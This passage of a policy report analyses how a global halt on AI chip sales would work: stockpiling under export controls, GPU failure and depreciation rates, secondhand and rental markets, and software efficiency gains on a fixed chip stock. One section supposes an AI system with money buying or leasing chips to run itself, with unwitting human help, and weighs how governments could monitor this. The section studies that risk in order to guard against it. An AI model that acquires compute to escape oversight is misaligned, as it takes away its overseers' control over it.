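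On these estimates, smuggling gave China far more computing power in 2025 than the H20 rush did. The 400,000 H20s sold that spring equal about 60,000 H100e, an eighth of the 480,000 H100e that smugglers brought in over the year. H100e counts greatly understate an H20's value for inference, so the comparison changes for that use.

### Did the stockpiles defeat the controls?

The table compares what buyers received with a year's demand or production at about the same time.

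| Stockpile | Amount received | Yearly rate | Months covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800s, late 2023 | $1 billion | $10.3 billion | about 1 |
| H20s, February to April 2025 | 400,000 chips | 1 to 1.8 million chips | 3 to 5 |
| Memory for Huawei's chips, December 2024 | 7 million stacks | 5.2 million stacks | 16 |
| Huawei's TSMC dies | 2.9 million dies | 1.9 million dies | 18 |

The A800 row compares one order with Nvidia's total Chinese revenue, which included products other than AI chips, so it somewhat understates the coverage. In the H20 row, the lower rate is the number sold in 2024 and the higher one is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of demand. The Fund campaigns for tighter controls. If demand is growing, each stockpile runs out sooner than the table suggests. For example, if demand grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's supply at today's rate lasts about eight and a half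 months.

DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, on H800s. The models impressed many Western researchers, and DeepSeek is now the best-known example for people who think stockpiles defeat controls. Grunewald and Fist reply that the controls had not yet had time to work, because DeepSeek bought its H800s before the October 2023 ban and those chips were only 10% to 30% less powerful than the versions sold elsewhere.

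The reply is fair, but it means that chips bought before the ban were still good enough to train a leading model more than a year later. A stockpile of finished chips therefore adds to the installed base for as long as the chips keep working, which does more than delay a control.

A stockpile of parts is different, because production uses it up. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign memory by the end of that year. They predicted that Chinese memory would then be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, when China could otherwise have made over 5 million. Epoch AI later forecast that the stockpile would last into 2026 and that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year, half of them with slower memory. The stockpile gave Huawei a year or more, in which it found a partial substitute.

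Stockpiles also appear to have fallen far short of demand. CNA reports that the price of an H200 server in mainland China tripled to about $900,000 in the year to October 2026. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was bans on advanced chips rather than money.

The record suggests that stockpiles delay the effects of export controls but don't defeat them. It can't show how a country would fare after several years without new chips, because China never stopped receiving them. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, and Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop such rentals. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre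 revenue the next year. Nvidia's total Chinese revenue in 2024 was $17.1 billion, so renting may have become more important than any stockpile.

### What would differ in a sudden global halt

Chinese companies could stockpile because they were competing for a small part of the world's supply. If every country expected a halt, all buyers would try to stockpile, and most of the extra chips one buyer got would be chips that another buyer couldn't get. Stockpiling would raise the world's total stock only if suppliers sold off their inventories or increased production.

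Production would be hard to increase quickly, because AI chips already take up most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Suppose governments had announced at the end of September 2026 that a halt on sales would begin in six months. About 39 million H100e had been sold by then, and normal growth would add another 23 million before the deadline. If suppliers managed to produce 20% more than normal during those six months, stockpiling would add 4.6 million. Normal sales during the notice period would therefore add about five times as much computing capacity as stockpiling.

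Suppliers would also try harder to beat the deadline. When the US restricts sales to China, Nvidia can usually sell the chips to someone else. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the November 2026 rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting. In a global halt there would be no other customers, so every chip that missed the deadline would be a lost sale.

Smuggling and renting would become less useful in a halt, however. Smugglers have supplied China with chips that factories kept making for other countries. If those factories stopped, smugglers could only move existing chips from one owner to another, and renters could only compete for machines already in service.

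A halt with no warning would prevent most stockpiling, but a global halt is difficult to impose suddenly because many governments would have to agree to it. The memory rule leaked almost four months before it took effect, even though only one government was writing it. If countries joined one at a time, buyers could keep buying from those that had not yet joined, as Chinese chipmakers have done with Japanese tools. Governments could reduce the problem by freezing shipments first and negotiating the details later. The US did something similar in October 2023, when it cancelled the grace period while Nvidia was still trying to ship its orders for the next year.

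## How long would installed chips keep working without replacements?

Most of the AI chips in service at the start of a halt would probably still work five years later. Counts of chips that operators physically replaced suggest that recent models fail at less than 1% a year, although those counts are small. Even a loss of 9% a year would leave 62% of the stock after five years. Owners normally retire chips well before they fail, to make room for better ones, and a halt would remove that reason.

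### Why owners retire chips that still work

A chip's physical life ends when it fails permanently. Its economic life ends when its work is worth less than its running costs, or when the owner can replace it with something more profitable. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price as an expense.

These lifetimes can differ by years. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, eight years after its launch. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. Cloud companies typically assume a lifetime of about six years in their accounts.

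An example with invented numbers shows why owners retire working chips. An old server uses $1 of electricity an hour and earns $5. A new server would use the same power and earn $40. If the data centre has no power to spare, the owner does better to replace the old server, even though it still makes a profit. Under a halt, the owner can't buy a new server and so keeps the old one as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

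For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, which are three generations older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and ran it for a year. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the V100s used about 40 times as much electricity per token as Blackwell B200s. Even so, the V100s' electricity cost about $0.20 per million tokens at US prices, while a commercial provider charged $0.88.

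The $0.20 is probably too low. It implies that 128 V100s draw only about 1.7 times as much power as eight B200s, but with both at their rated maximums, the V100s would draw nearly five times as much. Correcting for this would raise the cost to almost $0.60 per million tokens, not counting cooling, staff and rent. The V100 would then be only marginally profitable for a model of that size. The margin is much wider for small models. Cao and colleagues estimate that electricity for a model with 8 billion parameters costs $0.0014 per million tokens, against a price of $0.10.

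The V100 is an extreme case, since it made up very little of the world's computing capacity by 2026. The H100s and Blackwell chips that dominate the stock use far less electricity per token, so during a halt they would probably run until they failed rather than be retired because of power bills.

### The dispute over depreciation

Investors have been arguing about how long AI chips last because the answer affects reported profits. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. If its owner assumes a four-year life, the chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses. Assuming an eight-year life cuts that to $5,000 and raises reported profits, although the chip itself is the same. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate this expense by about $176 billion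 between 2026 and 2028.

Companies make different assumptions about how long their servers will last. In January 2025 Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026). Amazon instead shortened its estimate of server life.

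Several chief executives have argued that AI chips have long useful lives. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after fully writing them off, because computing is so scarce that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Satya Nadella of Microsoft argues that better software keeps old hardware productive. According to the iXBT article *Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a conference in Berlin that the practical life of a GPU had risen from about four years to eight or more. All three have a financial interest in this view, since long lifetimes raise Meta's and Microsoft's reported profits and make Nvidia's chips easier to sell.

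Rajgopal points out that a chip can still work without earning enough to justify its cost. That matters a lot to shareholders but little to a government planning a halt. Even if Burry is right about the accounts, the chips could run for another decade if nobody could buy better ones. Zuckerberg's remark is more relevant because it suggests that scarcity gave owners a reason to keep old chips even while new ones were arriving.

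### How often chips fail

The best-known failure data come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta describes training a model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected problems interrupted the run. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Scaled up to a year, this gives:

*(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year*

(The paper lists the 148 as 30.1% of the total, when it should be 35%. The counts do add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake.)

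Zeoli notes that people often misread this 9% as the share of chips that fail permanently. Meta was counting interruptions, and many of the faults that caused them are temporary. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) explains how GPUs recover. When part of the memory fails, the chip switches to a spare row. When the small processor that manages the GPU hangs, technicians restart the server, which took 23 hours in one case but left the GPU usable. A memory fault becomes permanent when the spare rows run out, and operators then replace the GPU. Physical damage to the circuit board is also permanent.

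Replacements are therefore a better guide to how fast the stock would shrink. Zeoli gives figures for Delta, the University of Illinois supercomputer that Cui and colleagues studied. Cao and colleagues recorded every part they replaced in their V100 cluster. The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 GPUs at any one time, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020). *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses records for more than 30,000, so Titan must have received over 11,000 replacements.

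| Machine | GPUs | Period | GPUs replaced | Replaced per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | 448 | 895 days | 4 | 0.36% |
| Delta, H100s | 608 | 146 days | 2 | 0.82% |
| Second-hand V100s | 128 | 1 year | 1 | 0.8% |
| Titan | 18,688 | nearly 7 years | over 11,000 | about 9% |

The three low rates are based on seven replaced GPUs in total. Only two of Delta's H100s were replaced, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Those H100s were also lightly used, with average utilisation of about 20% when Cui and colleagues measured it. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their V100s beforehand and rejected the weak ones.

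However, Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge ran a larger group, 27,756 V100s, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory error too serious for the chip to correct. That figure leaves out other kinds of failure, but it is hard to reconcile with claims that heavy use destroys GPUs within a few years. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an anonymous Google engineer's claim that they last one to three years. It also quotes Google's Amin Vahdat as saying that the company still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, though he does not say how many of the original chips are left.

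Titan's high rate is partly due to a manufacturing problem, and some replacements may have been part of planned repairs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan to justify an even higher rate of 30% a year, because GPUs there lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, Titan would have needed about 39,000 replacements, more than three times as many as the records suggest. The 2.8-year average may include only the GPUs that failed, leaving out those that kept working.

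For chips in the middle of their lives, a failure rate of 1% to 3% a year seems a reasonable estimate. A rate of 9% is pessimistic but possible, since chips in the Titan supercomputer failed at about that rate over the machine's whole life.

### How much of the stock would be left

If chips fail at a constant rate, the share still working is:

*share working after t years = (1 − annual loss)ᵗ*

| Annual loss | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | Time until half are left |
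|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

A halt on sales in October 2026 would eventually have left the world with about 39 million H100e. Five years later, 33 million would still work if 3% were lost each year, and 24 million if 9% were. Even at 20%, about 13 million would be left, roughly the number running at the end of 2025. Waiting for chips to wear out would therefore reduce the stock very slowly.

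Temporary faults reduce how much work the installed chips can do, though not how many there are. This matters especially in training, where one fault can stop thousands of chips at once. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which matches Meta's rate of interruptions scaled to that size.

Developers have become good at coping with interruptions to training. Meta's earlier OPT-175B run restarted more than 105 times in 60 days on 992 A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Per GPU, that is almost four times the rate of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. Despite its interruptions, the Llama 3 run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three problems in 54 days needed significant manual work.

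Keeping spare machines ready is part of the solution. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use. Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than the work itself requires. Under a halt, these spares would have to come from the existing stock, so the largest possible training run would be somewhat smaller than a count of working chips suggests. Inference would suffer less, because a fault stops only the copies of the model on the affected machine.

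### A fleet that grows old all at once

The existing stock of chips is very young because it has grown so fast. It grows 2.5-fold a year, so about half of its capacity comes from chips less than nine months old. Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so few are old enough that their owners would normally retire them.

Five years into a halt, the median installed chip would be nearly six years old, compared with nine months if growth continued. No H100 is that old yet, because Nvidia only began shipping them in late 2022, and Blackwell chips are two years younger. The low replacement rates from Delta might apply only to young chips.

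Engineers often describe failure rates over time as a bathtub curve, which is high at first, low in the middle and high again at the end. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures on Meta's AMD MI350X GPUs has more than halved from its peak as engineers solved problems that appeared only at large scale, which fits the first part of the curve. Some of these faults silently corrupt results without stopping the machine, so Meta repeats calculations and compares GPUs to find those whose results differ from their neighbours'.

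GPUs in the Titan supercomputer began to fail from a new cause in 2016, after about four years of service, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the study by Ostrouchov and colleagues. Silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the circuit boards. Failures were more common in GPUs that ran hotter or did more work.

The timing of failures can matter as much as the average rate. Suppose 2% of chips fail each year for five years and 15% a year after that. About 90% would still work after five years and 40% after ten. A constant loss of 9% a year would leave almost the same share after ten years, but only 62% after five. A fleet could therefore lose few chips in the first several years of a halt and then shrink quickly.

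A defect like Titan's would also do more damage today, because a few designs, especially Blackwell, provide so much of the world's capacity. Oak Ridge could replace its failed GPUs, but under a halt operators would have no new ones to install. They could probably slow the losses by running chips cooler and less intensively, which would reduce output somewhat.

### Spare parts and stripped servers

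A halt on AI chips would in effect include their high-bandwidth memory, because technicians cannot swap it out of a finished chip. But most companies that sell power supplies, cables, cooling equipment and ordinary processors also serve the rest of the computing industry, so a government that cut off these parts would disrupt far more than AI.

Some of these parts may fail more often than the GPUs do. Cao and colleagues had 58 incidents in their year of operation, and restarts or resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight required new parts:

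| Part | In the cluster | Replaced in one year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Processors | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| Network cards | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

Cao and colleagues report an overall device failure rate of 6.25%, but they divide all eight failures by the number of GPUs, which makes the GPUs look less reliable than they were and the processors much more reliable. If a halt did include ordinary processors, and 16% failed every year, only 60% would be left after three years. Many GPUs would then sit idle for lack of a working server. But five failures among old, second-hand processors are weak evidence about modern data centres, and in the Llama 3 run, processors caused only two of the 419 interruptions.

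Network equipment seems to last well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that at Alibaba, each month about 0.06% of the links between servers and switches failed and 0.05% of the switches had critical errors. Both rates are below 1% a year. Power supplies caused three interruptions in the Llama 3 run, which used about 2,000 servers. At that rate, roughly 1% of servers would have such a fault in a year.

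Operators who could not get new GPUs could take working ones out of broken servers. The next table shows the difference this would make after five years, assuming that GPUs fail independently and that a server needs all eight of its GPUs.

| Annual GPU loss | Servers with all eight GPUs working, no repairs | Full servers after regrouping GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 95% |
| 3% | 30% | 86% |
| 9% | 2% | 62% |

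The middle column overstates the damage, because a server with seven working GPUs can still run smaller models. But it shows that repair work matters more than the failure rate. Software can route work around a broken server without human help, as it mostly did for Llama 3, but a person has to move the GPUs.

Regrouping is easiest for hyperscalers, which own large numbers of identical servers and employ their own technicians. Other operators often depend on the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where repairs were slow mainly because of the wait for outside servicing. A halt that also banned manufacturers from repairing chips would therefore put many machines out of action at first. But Cao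 and colleagues managed without vendor support, so operators could probably learn to do much of the work themselves.

Governments might instead allow manufacturers to replace failed chips one for one, which would keep the stock constant. For a stock of 39 million H100e, an annual loss of 1% would require about 400,000 H100e of new chips a year. A 9% loss would require 3.5 million, nearly as much as the industry sold in the last quarter of 2025. Factories would have to stay open to make the replacements, and inspectors would have to confirm that every chip handed in had failed.

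## What difference does the secondhand market make?

Resale moves AI chips between holders without adding to the world's stock. In a halt, it would matter mainly by changing who has the chips and how easily a government can find them.

Resale can return idle or retired chips to service, as when Cao and colleagues built a working cluster from secondhand V100s. But old chips make up little of the world's capacity. AI chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e, or 4% of the 39 million sold by September 2026. The 39 million includes retired chips, so returning them to service would not raise the total.

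### Who sells used chips, and who can run them

According to Hashrate Index, an industry site, hyperscalers sell old hardware as they move to newer generations, and smaller cloud companies buy it to expand cheaply. Most of this trade goes through specialist resellers and firms that dispose of used IT equipment. Compute Exchange (2026) has also opened an online marketplace for used GPUs. It says buyers there have asked for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, but does not say how many it has sold.

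Some secondhand chips are nearly new. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips began to reach secondhand buyers in early 2026, mostly from cancelled orders and short leases. Barkr appraises collateral for lenders, so it gains if they see GPUs as a safe asset.

Lenders could become large sellers of used chips. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against a fleet of H100s. If a borrower defaulted on a loan of that size, the lender would have to sell roughly 80,000 H100s at April 2026 prices to recover the money. Such sales seem to have been rare so far, as Barkr knows of no modern GPU data centre that has closed for lack of customers. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* notes that lenders still have no good reference for what a used GPU will be worth.

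A buyer also needs somewhere to run the chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a used H100 is useless without power, cooling, networking and people who know how to operate it. The companies that have all of these are largely the ones that would be selling. Even experienced operators are short of sites. Barkr says that a lack of grid power or of equipment other than GPUs has delayed around half of the data centres planned for 2026.

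What else a buyer needs depends on how the chips are sold. A single A100 card draws a few hundred watts and fits in an ordinary server, which the buyer has to supply. Complete servers with eight GPUs sell about four times faster than single cards, according to Barkr's early data.

Nvidia's newest chips mostly come in racks of 72. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* puts the price of a GB300 rack at up to $6.5 million and that of its successor at up to $7.8 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives 50 megawatts as the power needed for about 24,000 GB300 chips, which works out at about 150 kilowatts per rack. Few buildings outside the data-centre industry could power or cool one. As these racks age, the secondhand market will have fewer chips that a small buyer could use.

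### What used chips cost

There seems to be no public estimate of the number or total value of used AI chips sold each year. Prices are a little better documented, but Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, warns that the published figures are mostly asking prices from particular sellers and do not establish a market price. The table combines several sources, so only large differences between its rows are meaningful.

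| Period | H100, to buy | H100, per hour | A100, to buy | A100, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to 2024 | over $40,000 at the peak | about $8 at the peak | no figure | $1.25 |
| 2025 | no figure | $1.70 to $2.10 late in the year | $8,000 to $18,000 | $1.35 in December |
| March to April 2026 | $25,000 to $30,000 | $2.35 | $10,000 to $15,000 | no figure |
| September to October 2026 | over half the launch price | $2.74 | a quarter of the launch price | higher than in January |

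The purchase prices for 2025 come from Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* and those for spring 2026 from Barkr. The autumn figures are from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026) ("A better return than Bitcoin"). Silicon Data also found that a B200 was selling for 158% of its launch price about a year after release.

The A100 figures conflict. Barkr's range of $10,000 to $15,000 is about what Epoch AI thinks Nvidia charged for a new A100. A fall to a quarter of that would leave $2,500 to $3,750. Large lots seem to sell for prices closer to the lower range. When a reseller listed a dismantled supercomputer with 9,600 A100s on eBay in October 2026, Tom's Hardware valued the A100s at about $24 million, or $2,500 each.

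Rents are easier to follow because several firms track them, and S&P has started publishing daily figures. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The $2.74 in the table is from an index of completed rentals, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate was higher, at $3.53.

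H100 rents rose even after Blackwell became widely available, because demand for AI agents grew faster than the supply of chips. Princeton CITP had reasonably predicted that H100s would become uneconomic at any rent by that point, since each new generation of chips would push down the value of the last. In December 2025, H100 rents had fallen about 70% from their peak, which seemed to support the prediction. Its reasoning would not apply under a halt, because no new generation would arrive.

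### Repairs and rebuilt gaming cards

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so other firms do it. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen such firms, which work mainly on H100s. One in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 chips a month and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. Another can repair 200 chips a month.

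Together, those two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year, about 2% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. If all dozen firms matched the larger of the two, the total would be 72,000 a year. Neither total shows how often chips fail, because the firms also fix fans and other minor parts, and some of the chips entered China before the ban.

A repair costs between $1,400 and $2,800, at most about a tenth of the price of a used H100. The repair firms' orders suggest that running restricted products without Nvidia's support is feasible, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that it was a nonstarter, technically and economically. During a halt, owners everywhere would have the same reason to repair their chips as Chinese owners do now.

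Workshops in China also rebuild gaming cards for AI. A common conversion doubles the memory of Nvidia's RTX 4090 from 24 to 48 gigabytes and adds a cooler slim enough for a server. Epoch AI's totals exclude these cards, and no reliable count of them exists.

The extra memory reduces the number of cards needed to hold a model. Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights need at least 21 cards with 24 gigabytes each, or 11 rebuilt ones. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026), Czech sellers were asking the equivalent of $1,100 to $1,300 for a used RTX 3090, an older card with 24 gigabytes. Twenty-one of them would cost around $25,000, less than one H100 in some listings. They would run the model slowly, because data would pass between cards over ordinary connections, and they would have almost no memory left for long contexts.

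### What would happen to the market in a halt

Prices would rise, probably a lot. Export controls have already made the newest chips scarce in China. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports that the price there of a server with eight B300s rose from about 4 million yuan to over 8 million ($1.1 million) as the United States closed smuggling routes. In October 2026 a B300 system that cost about $600,000 abroad reportedly sold in China for 18.5 million yuan, more than four times as much, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* ("Nvidia discloses rising GPU rental prices"), which cites the Financial Times.

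A ban raises prices only if it makes chips scarce. In 2024, two years after the first US export controls, renting a server with eight A100s cost $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. A global halt, however, would create a shortage as soon as the last deliveries arrived.

Higher prices might not bring more used chips onto the market. An H100 rented out all year at $2.74 an hour earns $24,000 before running costs, nearly as much as it would have sold for in April 2026, so an owner who can keep it rented has little reason to sell.

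During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers who had secured GPUs on flexible terms would not give them up even as prices rose, and that AI developers were renewing their contracts for old H100s. Half of the providers it asked were sold out, and even a batch of 64 H100s or H200s was hard to find. CoreWeave has extended some contracts for A100s, a chip from 2020, to 2029. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

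A halt would also remove the main source of used chips, because cloud companies would keep old servers they could not replace. The chips still for sale would come mostly from bankrupt firms, lenders and owners who had lost their power supply, and bankruptcies would be rarer because owners could charge high rents for their chips.

The chips that did change hands would become harder to trace. Suppose a government had a complete register of chips on the first day of a halt, and owners failed to report one sale in ten. After every chip had been sold three times, the government would have lost track of 27% of them. Small sales are the hardest to follow. NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* describes a Canadian who advertised more than 20 gaming cards on Facebook for up to $7,000 each and offered to meet buyers near a police station.

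Even an accurate register of owners might not show who was using the chips. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters. BNN Bloomberg reports that members of both parties in the US Congress have proposed requiring chips to be trackable after sale. But in a halt, such a rule would help only if it also covered chips already sold.

Large racks would be much easier to track because they are hard to move and a buyer needs a building with enough power to run them. Losing track of many older cards would matter less because the newest chips provide most of the world's capacity to run AI agents.

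### How much could an AI system buy?

An AI system with money and no chips could buy enough chips to run itself, but it would struggle to buy about as many as a leading developer uses. It would also need people or companies to sign contracts and house the hardware, knowingly or not. The table compares three possible purchases with the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

| Purchase | H100e | Rough cost | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
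|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 8 | $200,000 to $240,000 | 0.0005% |
| The 9,600 A100s listed on eBay | 3,000 | $60 million | 0.2% |
| 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion | 3% |

Eight H100s are enough to run Kimi K2.6. The eBay cluster has enough memory for about 600 instances of the model and 18,000 long contexts, though each would run slowly on chips this old. The cluster could also repeat the training of GPT-4 in roughly 200 days, going by OpenAI's original run on about 24,000 A100s. But it fills 300 racks, and its chips alone would draw nearly 4 megawatts. The listing ended without a confirmed sale, according to Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*.

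The purchase of 50,000 H100s is hypothetical. It matches the larger requests that Compute Exchange describes, but those requests may not have led to sales, and in early 2026 buyers had trouble renting even 64. Matching OpenAI's fleet would take nearly 600 clusters like that one, which would cost about $35 billion at the eBay price. All the AI chips sold in 2022 and 2023 combined would have slightly less capacity than that fleet.

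Leases transfer much more capacity than sales of used chips, and they come with power, cooling and staff. By renting Colossus 1, Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100e, a hundred times the capacity of the eBay cluster. Epoch AI reports that the deal, which includes part of Colossus 2, costs up to $15 billion a year. A government trying to stop an AI system from acquiring chips during a halt would therefore need to watch rental contracts even more closely than sales of used hardware.

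## Could a fixed stock of chips do more work each year?

Better software can get more work out of a fixed stock of chips, and in recent years it has probably added at least as much as new hardware. Researchers disagree about whether these gains could continue during a halt, because developers need chips to discover and test better software.

Effective compute is physical computing capacity multiplied by the useful work software gets from each unit of it. It can grow on the same chips in three ways. Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, better engineering gets more operations out of each chip, and owners can move chips from other work to frontier AI. The chips' top speed limits the gains from engineering, and their total number limits the gains from reallocation. Most of the argument is therefore about algorithms and data,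 which have no obvious limit.

### How fast software improves

The usual measure of software progress is how much less computation it takes to train a model of the same ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

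Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects other estimates. In the best known, Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computation needed for pre-training, the first pass over a large dataset, fell about threefold a year. Another paper led by Ho, in 2025, put the rate at sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a much higher rate.

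| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a forecast of 20× |

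The ranges are wide because developers rarely say how much computation they used, and because benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. One of Ho's papers, for example, assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI concedes that this is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. It still thinks "several times a year" is about right, because different methods support that estimate.

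MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for an ability falls after someone first achieves it. Frontier progress is how quickly better software would improve the best models if computation stayed fixed. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output.

The MIRI study measured catch-up by finding, for each of a series of scores on a general ability index, the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The median rate of progress was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the high result to two inefficient models. Removing them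 lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. The critic accepted this and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up, but argued that the method still overstates progress because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks.

Catch-up matters during a halt because it lowers the number of chips needed to match an existing system. Training a model the size of Grok 4 takes about 26,000 H100e for nine months. Two years later, matching that model would take about 2,900 H100e if software improved threefold a year, 100 if it improved 16-fold and 7 if it improved 60-fold. The last figure is hard to believe, but even threefold improvement would let many more organisations train such a model.

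### Frozen chips against growing chips

The frontier rate is the relevant one for the most capable systems. The next table compares software progress of threefold a year with the recent 2.5-fold growth in the world's chips, with both starting from 1.

| Years | Frozen chips, better software | More chips, same software | More chips and better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 | 56 |
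| 3 | 27 | 16 | 420 |

On these numbers, software alone adds more effective compute than hardware alone, but without a halt the world would have had both. After three years of a halt, effective compute would be 27 times its starting level, a sixteenth of what it would have been otherwise.

With a halt in chip supply, effective compute would take 22 months to grow as much as it would have grown in one year without a halt. Faster software improvement would shorten this delay. If software improved tenfold a year, the same growth would take 17 months.

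All this assumes that software would improve as quickly on frozen chips as it does now.

### Does better software need more chips?

Developers use a lot of computing to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. A University of Chicago team's review, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate.

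A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Cunningham and colleagues treat the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in staff, experimental computing and AI labour, weighted by what developers spend on each. Suppose a third of the money goes to staff and the rest to chips, and that both have been growing threefold a year, as has software efficiency. If the chips stop growing while hiring continues, research effort grows by:

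*3^(1/3) ≈ 1.4-fold a year*

Software progress would gradually slow to about the same rate. At 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would take more than five years to grow as much as it would have in one year without a halt, compared with 22 months at the old rate. The one-third share is only a guess based on an estimate of how much of the cost of training models goes to salaries. The calculation also leaves out AI labour, which could replace some of the missing growth.

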